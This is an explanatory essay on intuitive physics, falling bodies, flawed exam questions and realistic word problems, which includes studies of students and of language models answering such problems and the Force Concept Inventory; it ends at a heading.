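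But someone with the Galileo bias, who wrongly ignores the air, would also let go of both balls at once, and Oberle and colleagues' title describes the bias as influencing performance in the task. When the balls differ only in mass and the building is not very tall, they will do the same thing as someone with an accurate feel for falling. Balls that differ greatly in A/m are a better test, because participants have to release the slower ball first.

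### Was Aristotle right?

Aristotle held that heavier objects fall faster and that an object falls faster through a thinner medium. Rovelli argues that Aristotle's account is a good approximation to Newton's physics for bodies falling through air or water, though textbooks often present it as a mistake that Galileo corrected.

The argument starts from terminal speed. Since k is proportional to the density ρ of the fluid, the formula v_T = √(mg/k) becomes

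v = c√(W/ρ)

where W is the object's weight and c depends on its size and shape. The steady speed rises with the weight of the body and falls with the density of the medium, as Aristotle wrote. Aristotle's own rule has no square root, which Rovelli considers a forgivable omission given the mathematics of the time. This works well for things sinking in water. A steel marble in a pond is falling at very nearly its steady speed, about 1.4 metres per second, within half a metre. Rovelli also points out that buoyancy makes heavier things fall faster even if one ignores drag, because the push of the displaced air takes a larger share of a lighter ball's weight. This is true, but for Whitaker's 5-pound ball that share is about 0.2 percent.

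Aristotle also gave a numerical rule in *On the Heavens*: "if one weight is twice another, it will take half as long". Diagonal Argument applies this rule to the balls dropped from the window. The imitation golf ball fell in 1.64 seconds. By Aristotle's rule, it should have taken 1,240 times as long as the bowling ball, or more than 20 minutes. With Rovelli's square root, it should have taken about 40 seconds.

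The square-root rule fails because it describes steady fall, and few everyday falls last long enough to become steady. Diagonal Argument modelled an acorn with a terminal speed of 25 metres per second. After falling 20 metres, about the height of an average oak, it is moving at 17 metres per second. A lime is still well short of its terminal speed after 100 metres. Rovelli acknowledges this early phase, and notes that John Philoponus had already observed in the sixth century that a lead ball does not land in half the time of one half its weight. But Rovelli treats the phase as too fast for careful observation. The objection is that anyone can refute Aristotle's rule without measuring a speed, by dropping two stones, one twice as heavy as the other, and noticing that the lighter one does not take twice as long to land.

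Galileo made this objection too, and his numbers were also off. His character in *Two New Sciences* says that a 100-pound iron ball, after falling 100 cubits, beats a one-pound ball by two finger-breadths, and mocks anyone who would use that gap to hide Aristotle's error of 99 cubits. Drag would put the one-pound ball more than half a metre behind. However, according to Physics World's *The legend of the leaning tower*, Galileo reported a test in which a cannonball and a musket ball did not quite fall together, and he claimed equal speeds only for a vacuum.

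Rovelli's case is weakest when he compares Aristotle's relation to Newton with Newton's relation to Einstein. Diagonal Argument notes that even at 13,000 kilometres per second, special relativity's corrections to Newton are below a tenth of one percent. Aristotle's rule for falling times is wrong by a factor of about 140 when a golf ball and a bowling ball fall from an upstairs window. Galileo's rule is within a few percent, and a physicist can correct it for the air. Aristotle's law is therefore not a good approximation to everyday falls, although Rovelli is right that it gives the correct direction of the effect and that "they land together" is false in air.

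### The right ball for the wrong reason

Most untrained people believe, much as Aristotle did, that heavier things fall faster. Like him, they are usually right about which of two balls will land first but greatly overestimate the gap. *Intuitive physics of gravitational motion* (Vicovaro, Noventa and Battaglini, 2019) describes two identical plastic bottles, one full of water and one empty, dropped from a height of one metre. Most people expect the full one to land well ahead, but the two land almost together.

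Watching the fall does not correct this belief. The same researchers projected life-size simulations of falling spheres onto a wall and asked 30 students how natural each motion looked. The students rated high accelerations as natural for a wooden sphere and low ones as natural for a polystyrene sphere, even when the speeds were physically impossible. Such spheres do fall differently, because the polystyrene one weighs 5 grams and the wooden one 55, but the difference is far smaller than the students expected. By the researchers' estimate, air reduces the polystyrene sphere's average acceleration by about 13 percent over a fall of 2.2 metres and the wooden sphere's by about 1 percent. The polystyrene sphere therefore lands about 0.04 seconds later, nearly the same gap as between Whitaker's two balls after 30 metres.

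People also give the wrong reason. In studies that Potvin and colleagues review, undergraduates said that a heavier object falls faster because gravity pulls on it harder, and one graduate student cited Newton's law of gravitation in support. Gravity does pull harder on a heavier object, but the object also has more mass to accelerate, so in a vacuum it falls no faster than a lighter one. In air, the heavier of two balls of the same size falls faster because drag pushes equally hard on both at the same speed, which slows the lighter one more.

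Vicovaro suggests that the mistaken reason comes from holding things. A heavy object presses down on the hand harder than a light one, and people assume that it keeps pressing after they let go. In the 2014 experiment, half of the students held the box while they imagined dropping it. Weight influenced their ratings only slightly more than it influenced the other students' ratings, so the idea needs better evidence.

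The wrong reason leads to wrong answers when the objects differ in size. Riccioli's party dropped a walnut ball of about 2 ounces with a beech ball of nearly 5, and the walnut ball was 2 feet ahead when it reached the pavement. A lead ball of nearly 2 ounces beat a clay ball of 11 ounces by a foot. In both cases the lighter ball was smaller for its weight, so the air slowed it less. Someone who thinks that only gravity's pull matters would have expected the beech and clay balls to land first. The same person would correctly expect the metal-filled tennis ball to beat the ordinary one on Earth, but would wrongly expect the same result on the Moon.

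## Why do exams reward answers that are untrue of the real world?

Whitaker's answer key for the 5-pound and 50-pound balls was correct for a vacuum, but the students had to guess that Whitaker meant one. An answer key is correct relative to a model, a simplified description that keeps only some features of a situation. Examiners often don't state which features they kept, so the person answering has to work it out.

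*Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from mathematics lessons. Steve has four planks, each 2.5 metres long, and wants to saw them into 1-metre planks. Multiplying gives 10 metres of wood, which would make 10 planks. But each plank yields two 1-metre pieces and a half-metre offcut, so Steve gets only 8. If he had four containers of water holding 2.5 litres each, he could fill ten 1-litre bottles. The multiplication assumes that Steve can combine the leftovers, which he can do with water but not with planks.

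Examiners have good reasons to simplify. Few pupils could fully solve a problem about real objects, and Davis notes that real-world detail makes it harder for an examiner to be sure of the physics. Such detail can also be unfair. For example, the question about the ring on the plane may favour candidates who have flown. But if the examiner doesn't announce a simplification, the expected answer is false when the missing feature changes the result, as the offcuts do for Steve's planks.

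Examiners can also leave out a condition by accident. Davis found two questionable problems among the 75 on the practice physics exam. One was the problem about the two charges, and the other was about an electroscope, an instrument whose metal leaves spread apart when charged. The intended answer is that someone can charge it negatively with a positively charged rod and a grounding wire. But this also makes the leaves negative, which was one of the "wrong" options. That option is wrong only if nobody has grounded the instrument, a condition the exam's writers didn't state.

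### Two questions for fourth-graders

A question in the Spanish edition of the New York State Education Department's *Grade 4 Science* (2014) listed noon temperatures in March of 42, 45, 48 and 51 degrees. Pupils had to predict the fifth reading using the table and their knowledge of science, yet the rating guide for the department's *Grade 4 Elementary-Level Science Test* (2014) allowed credit only for 54°F. The guide is much more flexible on a question about why two students measured the same book as 10 and 6 paper clips long. Markers could accept that one student had unfolded a clip, overlapped the clips or turned them sideways.

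A guess of 54 is not absurd, because New York usually warms by two or three degrees a week in March. But the temperature on a particular day is often ten degrees above or below average, so four readings that rise by exactly three degrees are a coincidence and are little help in predicting the fifth.

The department's own classification supports the view that this question is about number patterns. Although the pupils had to predict something, the department listed the question under the skill "observe, identify, and communicate patterns", not under the separate skill of making predictions from prior experience or information.

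The 2011 test, which the New York State Education Department also published in Spanish as *4° Grado Nivel Primario Examen de Ciencias* (2011), included a similar but sound question. Pupils saw a week of sunrise and sunset times for a New York city, with the fourth day missing. Sunrise came a minute later each day and sunset a minute earlier, so the missing times are 5:45 a.m. and 8:19 p.m. The method works here because the Earth's motion is regular and the pupils had readings from both sides of the gap. A child can solve both questions with the same arithmetic, so correct answers don't show whether the child knows that the method works for sunrise and sunset times but not for the weather. Davis points out that a computer program would need only a rule for continuing a number sequence to get 54.

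Davis also criticises a second question, in which a student notices that a bicycle moves faster on a smooth road than on a rough one. The expected answer is that the smooth road has less friction, and the other options are more friction, less gravity and more gravity. Davis says that the physics is wrong, and that a person or machine answering the question could be "penalized for knowing too much physics".

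Davis is right that sliding friction doesn't slow the wheel. When a wheel of radius r rolls forward at speed v and turns at a rate ω, the part touching the road moves at

v − ωr

relative to the road. For a wheel that rolls without slipping, this is zero. Sliding friction takes energy from a moving object at a rate equal to the force times the speed of sliding, so here it takes none. Once the tyre grips, extra grip hardly matters, while on ice, where there is very little friction, a cyclist can barely ride at all.

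Davis guessed that a rough road slows a bicycle because there is "too much up and down". *Cycling on rough roads* (2024) supports this guess with a model in which the bicycle and rider are a mass on a spring. Bumps compress and stretch the spring, the rider's body absorbs some of the energy, and the rider feels the loss as resistance. In this model, doubling the road's roughness quadruples the resistance.

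But the answer key is easier to defend than Davis allows. Tyres also lose energy because they flatten where they touch the road and don't return all the energy when they spring back. Many people call this rolling friction, though its usual name is rolling resistance, and *Cycling on rough roads* counts it separately from the effect of the bumps. In Curriculum Visions' worksheet *Rolling friction* (2011), schoolchildren have to name the kind of friction that occurs when a person pushes a bicycle with the brakes off. If "friction" covers everything about the road that resists the bicycle, "less friction" is correct, and it is clearly the best of the four options, which is what the exam told pupils to choose.

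The forces differ greatly in size, though. For a bicycle and rider weighing 80 kilograms together, rolling resistance on a good road is about 3 newtons, while skidding with both wheels locked would produce about 550. A pupil who pictures the tyre rubbing along the road will get the mark despite having the wrong mechanism in mind. A pupil who knows that friction lets a tyre grip, and who thinks a smooth road gives a better grip, may choose "more friction" and lose the mark. An expert would probably guess what the examiner wanted, but the pupil most at risk has learned that a rolling wheel doesn't slide and not yet how loosely people use the word "friction".

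Davis's two examples come from two tests with more than 40 questions each, and Davis did not count how many of the other questions were faulty. The examples show that such questions get into official exams, but not how often.

### How old is the captain?

Pupils often go along with questions that make no sense. In the 1970s, a group of French mathematics educators believed that children check whether the numbers in a problem have anything to do with the question. One of them tested this by telling 97 pupils in the second and third years of primary school that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asking how old the captain was. 76 of them worked out an age from the numbers. The elementary-school team of the IREM de Grenoble then gave similar problems to 13 classes and asked the pupils what they thought of them (*Quel est l'âge du capitaine ?*, 1979).

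| Response | Younger pupils (years 2–3) | Older pupils (years 4–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an age and expressed no doubt | 127 | 23 |
| Gave an age but expressed doubt | 16 | 13 |
| Said that nobody could answer | 20 | 74 |
| Estimated an age without using the numbers | 0 | 5 |
| Left the page blank | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 171 | 118 |

Some of the children who gave an age were thinking about the real world. One pupil, asked the age of a shepherd with 125 sheep and 5 dogs, explained that adding gives 130 and subtracting gives 120, which are both too big, but dividing gives 25, which is all right. The child used knowledge of how old shepherds can be to choose the operation, not to question the problem. Nine of the 28 pupils in one class refused to work out a captain's age from sheep but then said that a teacher with 7 rows of 4 tables must be 28. Another child, reminded that he was not really 20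 years old, replied that it was the adult's fault for not giving him the right numbers.

Most of the older French pupils saw that the captain problem was impossible, but problems with a less obvious catch still mislead children of that age and older. De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer, in *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World*, review two studies that used pairs of problems, one with 13- and 14-year-olds in Northern Ireland and one with 10- and 11-year-olds in Belgium. One problem in each pair was ordinary, such as adding the 8 kilometres that Chris walked in the morning to the 15 he walked in the afternoon. The other looked similar but required some thought about the situation. For example, pupils were told that Bruce lives 17 kilometres from school and Alice lives 8, and had to say how far apart they live. The answer is 9 kilometres if they live in the same direction from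 the school, 25 if they live in opposite directions, and otherwise somewhere in between.

Another of these problems, an example from the Colorado Department of Education, asks for the temperature after someone pours a jug of water at 80°F and a jug at 40°F into one container. Anyone who has mixed hot and cold water in a bath knows that the result will be somewhere in between, about 60°F here. A pupil who adds the temperatures as if counting apples gets 120°F.

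The Belgian researchers gave ten such pairs to 75 pupils and counted a response as realistic if the pupil gave an unrealistic answer but added a realistic comment. Even so, only 17 percent of the responses to the harder problems were realistic. The share was 49 and 59 percent on two of these problems, and no higher than 17 percent on any of the other eight. Researchers in Germany, Japan, Switzerland, Venezuela and elsewhere have found the same tendency.

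### The unwritten rules

De Corte and colleagues suggest that pupils learn unwritten rules from years of standard problems. Under these rules, every problem makes sense and has one exact numerical answer, which pupils find by doing arithmetic with the numbers in the problem, almost certainly all of them. Pupils can ignore any conflict between the story and what they know about the world. A 13-year-old interviewed in Northern Ireland said she knew the real-world facts but would never think of including them, because "Math isn't about things like that."

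De Corte and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for these rules, but the rules work on many school-style problems. Strohmaier and colleagues cite an analysis of two large collections of word problems in which computer programs got 60 to 80 percent of the answers right even with the questions deleted. If pupils can work out the answer from the numbers and the story alone, they have little reason to think about the situation.

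Attempts to get more realistic answers also support this explanation. Warning pupils that some problems might be unsolvable, and inviting them to mark those problems and explain why, had weak effects at best. Changing the setting had a much larger effect. In a study by Thomas DeFranco and Frances Curcio, 20 children were asked how many 40-seat buses 328 senior citizens would need. Dividing gives 8.2, so the answer is 9, but only two children gave a realistic answer. When the children had to order minivans for a party by phone, 16 of 20 ordered sensibly. The study was small and the two tasks were not identical, but a gap this large suggests that most of the children knew you cannot order a fifth of a vehicle and did not think this mattered on a test. *The effect of word problem formulation on the realistic reactions* also gives poor understanding of the situation as a possible cause, which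 may explain unrealistic answers to some other problems but is unlikely to explain the answers to this one.

Teaching can help too. In *Teaching Realistic Mathematics Modeling in the Elementary School*, Verschaffel and De Corte taught a fifth-grade class to treat word problems as descriptions of real situations. Over five units of about two and a half hours each, the pupils worked on problems in small groups and then discussed them as a class. Their answers became more realistic than those of two classes that followed the usual lessons, and a German study had similarly promising results. These were small experiments, and the classes differed in their problems, their teaching methods and what the teachers rewarded, so it is hard to know which of these differences mattered.

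Some schools have tested for realism on purpose. The journalist Wendy Wu reported that a school in Nanchong, China, put the captain problem on a fifth-grade mathematics exam, and that education officials defended it as a test of critical thinking. One pupil answered that the captain must be at least 18, because minors cannot legally operate a vessel. Another answered that the captain was 36 and so narcissistic that he had matched the number of animals to his age.

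Many teachers also follow the unwritten rules of word problems. Verschaffel, De Corte and Borghart (1997) gave 332 student teachers 14 word problems, including seven for which the obvious arithmetic gives an unrealistic answer. The student teachers answered those seven unrealistically 52 percent of the time. When they marked pupils' work, they scored 56 percent of the unrealistic answers as correct, compared with 47 percent of the realistic ones. With these markers, a pupil who answered realistically would on average have done worse than one who just did the arithmetic. The same can happen in physics to a pupil who thinks about the air or the weather, because the mark depends partly on knowing what examiners expect.

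### Language models and the same problems

Strohmaier and colleagues gave five OpenAI models 287 word problems, five times each, with only the instruction "You're solving a mathematical word problem", and marked the answers by hand. The models did very well on ordinary problems. On 20 problems from PISA, an international test on which 15-year-olds averaged 41 percent, o3 got everything right. It also solved new versions that the researchers wrote in case the originals had been in its training data.

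The models did less well on 39 classic problems from the studies of pupils, including the captain problem. GPT-3.5-turbo gave acceptable answers 51 percent of the time, and o3 and GPT-5 about 80 percent. These scores are far above the 17 percent in Belgium, even though the scoring was stricter for the models. Strohmaier and colleagues did not accept an answer if the model wrote that something was odd and then did the arithmetic anyway. GPT-4.1 did this with a problem about peaches, writing that Jill had minus three of them, "which is unusual".

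One of the hardest classic problems was about tying short ropes together to reach between two poles. Dividing the distance by the length of each rope gives too few ropes because the knots use up some of the length. Only one of the 25 answers, from GPT-5, was right.

Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models do not make sense of word problems, because they turn text directly into a likely answer without building a picture of the situation. The scores alone don't establish this. On problems that need real-world knowledge, o3 took the context into account in 85 percent of its answers. Pupils who can picture a sawn plank also answer 10 to the plank problem, so an unrealistic answer does not show that whoever gave it cannot picture the situation. The instruction may also have signalled to the models, as a mathematics lesson does to children, that the unwritten rules apply. Strohmaier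 and colleagues think it very likely that training or prompting the models to check for realism would improve their scores. The newest model they tested, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, so the results don't show how current models would do.

They also worry that a chatbot may approve a pupil's unrealistic answer or correct a realistic one, as the student teachers did. They did not test this, but o3 answered 29 percent of the nonsensical problems without pointing out anything wrong.

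## Can students answer physics questions correctly without understanding or believing the physics?

University physics students often calculate the right answer to a problem about forces while holding much the same beliefs about motion as people who have never taken a physics course. In the early 1980s, Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes at Arizona State University began developing a test to reveal these beliefs, which ordinary exams do not show.

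### A test made from wrong answers

Halloun and Hestenes asked students to answer simple questions about motion in their own words. They then made the questions multiple choice, using the most common written answers that reflected untaught beliefs as the wrong options. *Multiple Choice Concept Tests*, a chapter of a University of Maryland dissertation, describes how they refined this test, the Mechanics Diagnostic Test, over three years with more than 1,000 students. Students they interviewed after the test repeated almost all of their answers and were hard to talk out of them.

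Halloun and Hestenes published the first results in 1985. Four professors had taught the same calculus-based course in very different ways. One built the lectures around careful definitions and logical arguments, one worked through many problems, one filled the lectures with demonstrations and had won two teaching awards, and one was new to teaching physics and followed the book. The first three classes each gained 13 percentage points on the test, and the newcomer's class gained 11. Halloun and Hestenes concluded that under traditional lectures, students' grasp of the basic concepts hardly depends on who is lecturing.

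In 1992 Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published an improved version, the Force Concept Inventory. It had 29 questions, 14 of them unchanged from the earlier test. A later revision has 30 questions.

In one multiple-choice question, a rocket drifts sideways through space with no force on it. Its engine fires for a while at a right angle to the drift and then shuts off, and the student chooses one of five drawn paths for what happens next. With the engine off, no force acts on the rocket, so it continues in a straight line in the diagonal direction it had at shutoff. *A methodology for generating subquestions for the Force Concept Inventory* (Hull, Yasuda and Mae, 2024) lists the misconception each wrong path is meant to catch. A student who thinks the last force to act decides the motion will choose the path that points along the engine's push. A student who thinks the rocket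 gets its original impetus back will choose one of two paths that return to the sideways direction, one of which also fits the idea that the engine's impetus gradually runs out. The last wrong path fits the idea that the engine's push takes time to have its full effect.

A student who answers correctly has passed over several tempting mistakes, which is better evidence of understanding than a correct number at the end of a calculation, but it isn't conclusive. Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer interviewed 20 high school students about their answers and found that few had understood a concept and still chosen a wrong option, but that correct answers without Newtonian reasoning were "fairly common". They advised teachers to treat any score below about 80 percent as an upper limit on what the student understands.

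### High marks and weak concepts

Eric Mazur had taught introductory physics at Harvard for six years when he came across Halloun and Hestenes's articles. His students did well on problems he considered difficult and gave him good evaluations, so he expected them to do well on the concept test. According to *Background*, another chapter of the same dissertation, one student asked whether to answer as Mazur had taught them or "by the way I think about these things". The class scored only a little better on the test than on its last midterm, which Mazur thought was far harder.

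In 1991 Mazur put two problems about electric circuits on a midterm. In the first, a battery lights three identical bulbs, A, B and C, connected one after another, and closing a switch lets the current bypass C. Students had to say how closing the switch would change the brightness of the bulbs, the current, the voltages and the power. If each bulb has resistance R and the battery's voltage is V, the current is V/(3R) with the switch open. Closing the switch leaves two bulbs in the path, so the current rises to V/(2R), A and B get brighter and C goes out. The second problem was a standard textbook exercise on the same concepts, in which students had to set up equations and calculate a current and a voltage.

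Students averaged 4.9 out of 10 on the bulb problem and 6.9 on the calculation, although most physics instructors would call the bulb problem easier. About 40 percent got only the part about bulb C right, and Mazur suspected they thought the battery supplies the same current whether the switch is open or closed. Many students got full marks on the calculation but 2 points or fewer on the bulb problem. Mazur found the same gap on other pairs of problems for the rest of the semester, so it was probably not specific to this pair.

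Solving more problems doesn't seem to give students a much better understanding of the physics. In 2002 Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak reported on university students in South Korea who had each solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook-style physics problems, about 1,500 on average. The students had little trouble with the formulas or the mathematics, but they still had many well-known misconceptions about mechanics. Those who had solved more problems understood the concepts hardly any better than those who had solved fewer. Since everyone had solved at least 300, the study can't show whether the first few hundred helped.

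An ordinary course may even reward students for not thinking about what the formulas mean. David Hammer, then a graduate student at Berkeley, interviewed five students repeatedly during an introductory course and described two of them, whom he called Liza and Ellen. Liza learned formulas on the authority of the professor and the book. Ellen tried to connect them to her own experience. One homework problem was about two balls that leave the same height h at the same speed v₀, one thrown horizontally and one straight down. The horizontal ball lands when

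h = ½gt²

and the other when

h = v₀t + ½gt²

Liza wrote out equations for both balls and, with some difficulty, showed that the one thrown down lands first. Ellen said this was obvious, because that ball starts with a greater downward speed and travels the same distance. Liza almost certainly had the common sense to see this too, but she never mentioned it.

Ellen's approach stopped working after a few weeks, when the course reached topics on which her intuitions disagreed with Newton. She scored below average on the second midterm and finished with a B by adopting Liza's approach. Liza got a B+. Hammer regarded these findings as tentative because they came from a handful of students.

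### How much do courses change?

A class that starts with a high score has less room to improve than one that starts low. In 1998 Richard Hake published a survey of concept-test results that allowed for this by using the normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a class achieves:

⟨g⟩ = (average after − average before) / (100 − average before)

In Halloun and Hestenes's data, scores rose from 38 to 53 percent in algebra-based classes and from 52 to 64 percent in calculus-based classes. The algebra-based classes gained more points (15 versus 12), but they also had more points left to gain (62 versus 48). The formula divides the points gained by the points available, which gives 0.24 for the algebra-based classes and 0.25 for the calculus-based classes, so both learned about a quarter of what they had not known.

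Hake's survey covered 62 courses with 6,542 students. The 14 traditional courses had an average normalised gain of 0.23. The other 48, in which students spent time discussing problems with each other and testing their ideas, averaged 0.48. A class that started at 45 percent would finish at about 58 with the first gain and 71 with the second. The normalised gain had almost no correlation with the starting score (0.02), so Hake could use it to compare courses that started at different levels. Instructors volunteered their results, and Hake acknowledged that those whose courses had gone badly were less likely to do so. This probably inflates the average for the active courses, but it is unlikely to account for the whole difference, because all but seven of them did better than every traditional course.

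A gain of 0.23 is small, and researchers often cited such results as evidence that ordinary physics teaching does little to correct misconceptions. Donley and Ashcraft (1992), in *The methodology of testing naive beliefs in the physics classroom*, objected that many of the studies behind this claim couldn't support it. Some had tested only students who had already taken a course and compared them with an imaginary group that made no mistakes. Others had compared students who chose physics with students who didn't, although the two groups may have differed before the course.

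Donley and Ashcraft tested 156 students at Cleveland State University on five of McCloskey's drawing problems. They tested some physics students before the lectures on motion and different but comparable students afterwards, so that nobody in the comparison improved merely by seeing the problems twice. These are the percentages who drew the right path:

| Problem | Basic course, before | Basic course, after | Advanced course, before | Advanced course, after |
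|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble leaving a spiral tube | 54 | 84.5 | 55 | 74 |
| Softball coming off a whirled string | 39.5 | 66.5 | 64 | 74 |
| Bomb dropped from a plane | 14.5 | 27.5 | 42 | 43 |
| Ball going over a cliff | 64.5 | 68.5 | 65 | 78 |
| Ball breaking loose from a pendulum | 11 | 20.5 | 23 | 62 |

Only three of these gains were statistically significant: those on the tube and string problems in the basic course, and on the pendulum problem in the advanced course. Donley and Ashcraft think mistakes about curved paths are easier to correct because a student needs only one idea, that an object with no force on it goes straight, while the falling bomb problem requires the student to combine a steady motion with an accelerating one.

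They also repeated the experiment with Halloun and Hestenes's 36-question test. The basic students' total score rose from 38 to 44 percent, which could be chance, but their score on the two questions about curved motion improved significantly. Nineteen of the 36 questions were about speed, so the improvement on curved motion had little effect on the total.

Donley and Ashcraft showed that traditional courses teach something and that a single total score can hide it. They did not show that the courses teach enough, since nearly three-quarters of the basic students still drew the bomb's path wrongly after the lectures. They also could not tell from the drawings whether the students who improved had changed their beliefs. They acknowledged that a student might memorise the right path and draw it without giving up the old belief, but they preferred drawings to interviews because an interviewer's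 questions can lead a student towards the right answer.

### What makes sense and what a scientist would say

An ordinary test would have recorded only one of the two answers that the student who questioned Mazur had in mind. In *Effects on assessment caused by splits between belief and understanding*, McCaskey, Dancy and Elby (2003) had students take the FCI as usual, then go through it again and mark both the answer they really believed and the answer they thought a scientist would give. The two answers differed on many questions, more often for women than for men.

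When Timothy McCaskey and Andrew Elby interviewed students about these splits, they found that some were marking a conflict between what they had been taught and what made sense to them, so a split didn't mean that the student thought the physics was false (*2004 PERC Proceedings*, PER-Central, 2005). Someone can be certain that the Earth is spinning and yet find it strange that the ground feels motionless. McCaskey and Elby therefore changed the instructions to ask students for the answer that made the most intuitive sense to them and the answer a scientist would give.

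Redish and Hammer (2008), in *Reinventing College Physics for Biologists*, used this version at the University of Maryland with about 200 students who were starting their second semester of physics. About two-thirds had taken a reformed first-semester course designed to help them connect physics with their intuitions, and the rest had taken a traditional one. Four of the questions were about Newton's third law, under which a small car and a heavy truck push on each other equally hard when they collide. Most people feel that the truck must push harder. The results, rounded to the nearest 5 percent, were:

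| Answer to the third-law questions | Traditional course | Reformed course |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and made intuitive sense to the student | 25% | 75% |
| Correct as the scientist's answer only | 20% | 10% |
| Wrong | 55% | 15% |

After the traditional course, then, more than 40 percent of the correct answers came from students who found a different answer more intuitive. These answers would have earned full marks on an ordinary test. Redish and Hammer call the data preliminary. Students weren't assigned to the courses at random, although many seem to have chosen based on their timetables, and one of the two researchers usually taught the reformed course.

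A course should try to change both the answer students think a scientist would give and the answer that makes sense to them. After the traditional course, 55 percent of students' guesses about what a scientist would say were wrong, so many students still needed to learn the physicist's answer. But if a course changes only that answer, students can pass the exam and still expect the truck to push harder. Outside the classroom, they are likely to use the answer that makes sense to them, which is also harder to change.

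*Students know what physicists believe, but they don't agree* (Gray, Adams and colleagues, 2008) reports a similar pattern in students' attitudes to physics. Students in three introductory courses at the University of Colorado responded to 42 statements about physics, once for themselves and once as they thought a physicist would. On a statement about thinking of physics in everyday life, 48 to 67 percent of students, depending on the course, gave different responses for themselves and for a physicist. Students had a good idea of physicists' attitudes at the start, and a semester of teaching hardly changed it. Their own attitudes moved further from the physicists' in the calculus-based course. The study measured opinions about physics rather than beliefs about how objects move, but it suggests that teaching people what experts think is not enough to make them agree.

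Teachers can correct an intuitive answer without telling students that their intuition is wrong. Redish and Hammer worried that lessons built around students' mistakes teach them to ignore what they know about the world. One of their worksheets is about a lens that projects an image of a light bulb. Covering half the lens dims the whole image, because light from every part of the bulb passes through every part of the lens, but most people expect half the image to disappear. The worksheet pairs this with a question about covering half the bulb, which does remove half the image, so students learn that their intuition was sound but applies to a different situation.

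The third law can be treated similarly. People are right that a collision between a car and a truck does more to the car. The forces on the two vehicles are equal in size, but by a = F/m the lighter one changes speed much more. A student who learns this can still expect the car to be affected more, and give up only the idea that the truck pushes harder.

Some students may have trouble with the words as well as the physics. *Comparing and Contrasting Different Methods for Probing Student Epistemology* (McCaskey, 2009) follows one student through a semester of group exercises and interviews. The student repeatedly struggled with the different meanings of words such as "force", which made it harder for her to connect the physics with common sense.

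On some questions, the taught answer needs correcting. For example, teachers in Potvin and colleagues' study wrongly applied the rule for a vacuum to objects falling through air.

### Old beliefs beneath correct answers

People who accept the physics and find that it makes sense may still hold their earlier belief. In 2012 the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel had adults with many years of science education judge statements as true or false as fast as they could. Some statements were true in both science and a child's untaught view, such as that the Moon goes around the Earth. Others used the same ideas but were true in only one of the two views, such as that the Earth goes around the Sun. People were slower and less accurate on the second kind in all ten subjects tested, which included mechanics, evolution and fractions. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that learning the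 science suppresses the earlier belief without erasing it.

Potvin and colleagues found the same kind of delay with falling objects. Brain scans suggest a possible reason. Steve Masson and colleagues in Montréal showed people drawings of electric circuits, including impossible ones in which a single wire from a battery lights a bulb. People trained in physics showed more activity than novices in frontal brain areas associated with holding back a response. Lorie-Marlène Brault Foisy and colleagues found a similar difference with a misconception in mechanics. In 2021 Geneviève Allaire-Duquette and colleagues scanned 25 people with physics doctorates. The participants were slower and less accurate when judging naive ideas than when judging comparable statements, and their frontal areas were more active.

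The scans are weaker evidence than the response times. The same frontal areas are active in many tasks that require effort, so the extra activity shows that the judgement was hard, but not necessarily that the person was suppressing an old belief. The delays are better established, since they appear in several fields and even among physicists.

This evidence doesn't contradict Donley and Ashcraft's. A course can greatly increase the number of students who draw the right path without removing the old belief, which can return when they have to answer quickly. Keeping that belief doesn't show that a person lacks understanding, since physicists with doctorates keep it too. Unlike beginners, physicists who are given time recognise when the old belief is misleading and know why.

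### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Estimating how often correct answers on the FCI are false positives, chosen without the right understanding, requires finding out why students chose them. Hull and colleagues describe interviews with ten Japanese university students who thought aloud while taking the test. The students gave 26 correct answers out of 40 on the four rocket questions, and the researchers judged three of the 26 to be false positives. One student admitted to guessing. Another chose the correct path for the rocket after its engine shuts off but thought a forward force was still acting on it, which is the impetus belief that the question was written to detect.

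The question most prone to false positives describes a car pushing a broken-down truck at a constant speed. The correct answer is that the car and the truck push on each other equally hard, which follows from Newton's third law whether or not the speed is constant. Many students choose this answer because they remember that forces balance when speed is constant. That rule comes from the first law and applies to the forces acting on a single object, such as the car's push on the truck and the friction holding the truck back. When the car speeds up, the two vehicles still push on each other equally hard, but a student who was relying on the constant speed will say that the car pushes harder.

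Jun-ichiro Yasuda and colleagues measured this problem in 2018 by adding subquestions that covered the steps needed to answer a question. They counted a correct answer as real only if the student also got all of its subquestions right. For a mid-level student, false positives on four of the 30 questions raised the score by about 10 percent. That figure may be somewhat too high, because a student who understands the original question can still get a subquestion wrong. It also leaves out any false positives on the other 26 questions, though the researchers chose three of the four because students often got them right for the wrong reasons.

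Wrong answers can also mislead. One question is about the path of a ball that falls from a moving plane, as seen from the ground. A student who pictures the fall from inside the plane may choose the path that goes straight down.

Students who seem to know the physics can still give wrong answers. *Using Context to Probe for Coherence within Physics Topics* describes how Richard Steinberg and Mel Sabella compared University of Maryland students' answers on the Force Concept Inventory (FCI) with the same students' final exam answers. One FCI question is about an elevator that a cable lifts at constant speed. The upward pull equals the downward pull of gravity, but many students say the upward pull is larger. The matching exam problem asked students to draw and compare the forces on a steel ball on a platform moving down at constant speed. Of 28 students, 15 got the elevator question right and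 25 got the ball problem right.

The students took the exam a week after the FCI, and it counted towards their grades, so some of them may have revised in between or tried harder. The direction of motion could also have explained the difference. In 1999, different classes got ungraded upward and downward versions of both problems. In both directions, 76 to 84 percent of students answered the written problem correctly, compared with 40 to 60 percent for the multiple-choice one. In Cooke and Breedin's experiment, people without a college physics course did better when they had options to choose from. Options may have hurt students on the elevator question because they included the answer that untaught belief suggests. The exam asked for a diagram of forces, which may have reminded students of the method they had learned in class.

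On the third law, the exam was harder than the FCI. The exam problem involved two carts stuck together and pulled in opposite directions by hanging weights, and its writer designed it so that repeating "equal and opposite" would not be enough to solve it. Of the 36 students who had answered all four of the FCI's third-law questions correctly, 12, or one in three, could not apply the law to this unfamiliar problem.

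Students can also find the answers. In an online course that Hull taught, several students who had otherwise done poorly got all 30 FCI questions right, even though they received credit just for taking part. Hull and colleagues suggest replacing leaked questions with subquestions. Leaks are also a problem when testing language models on the FCI, because a model may have learned from pages containing the answers.

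### One concept or many pieces

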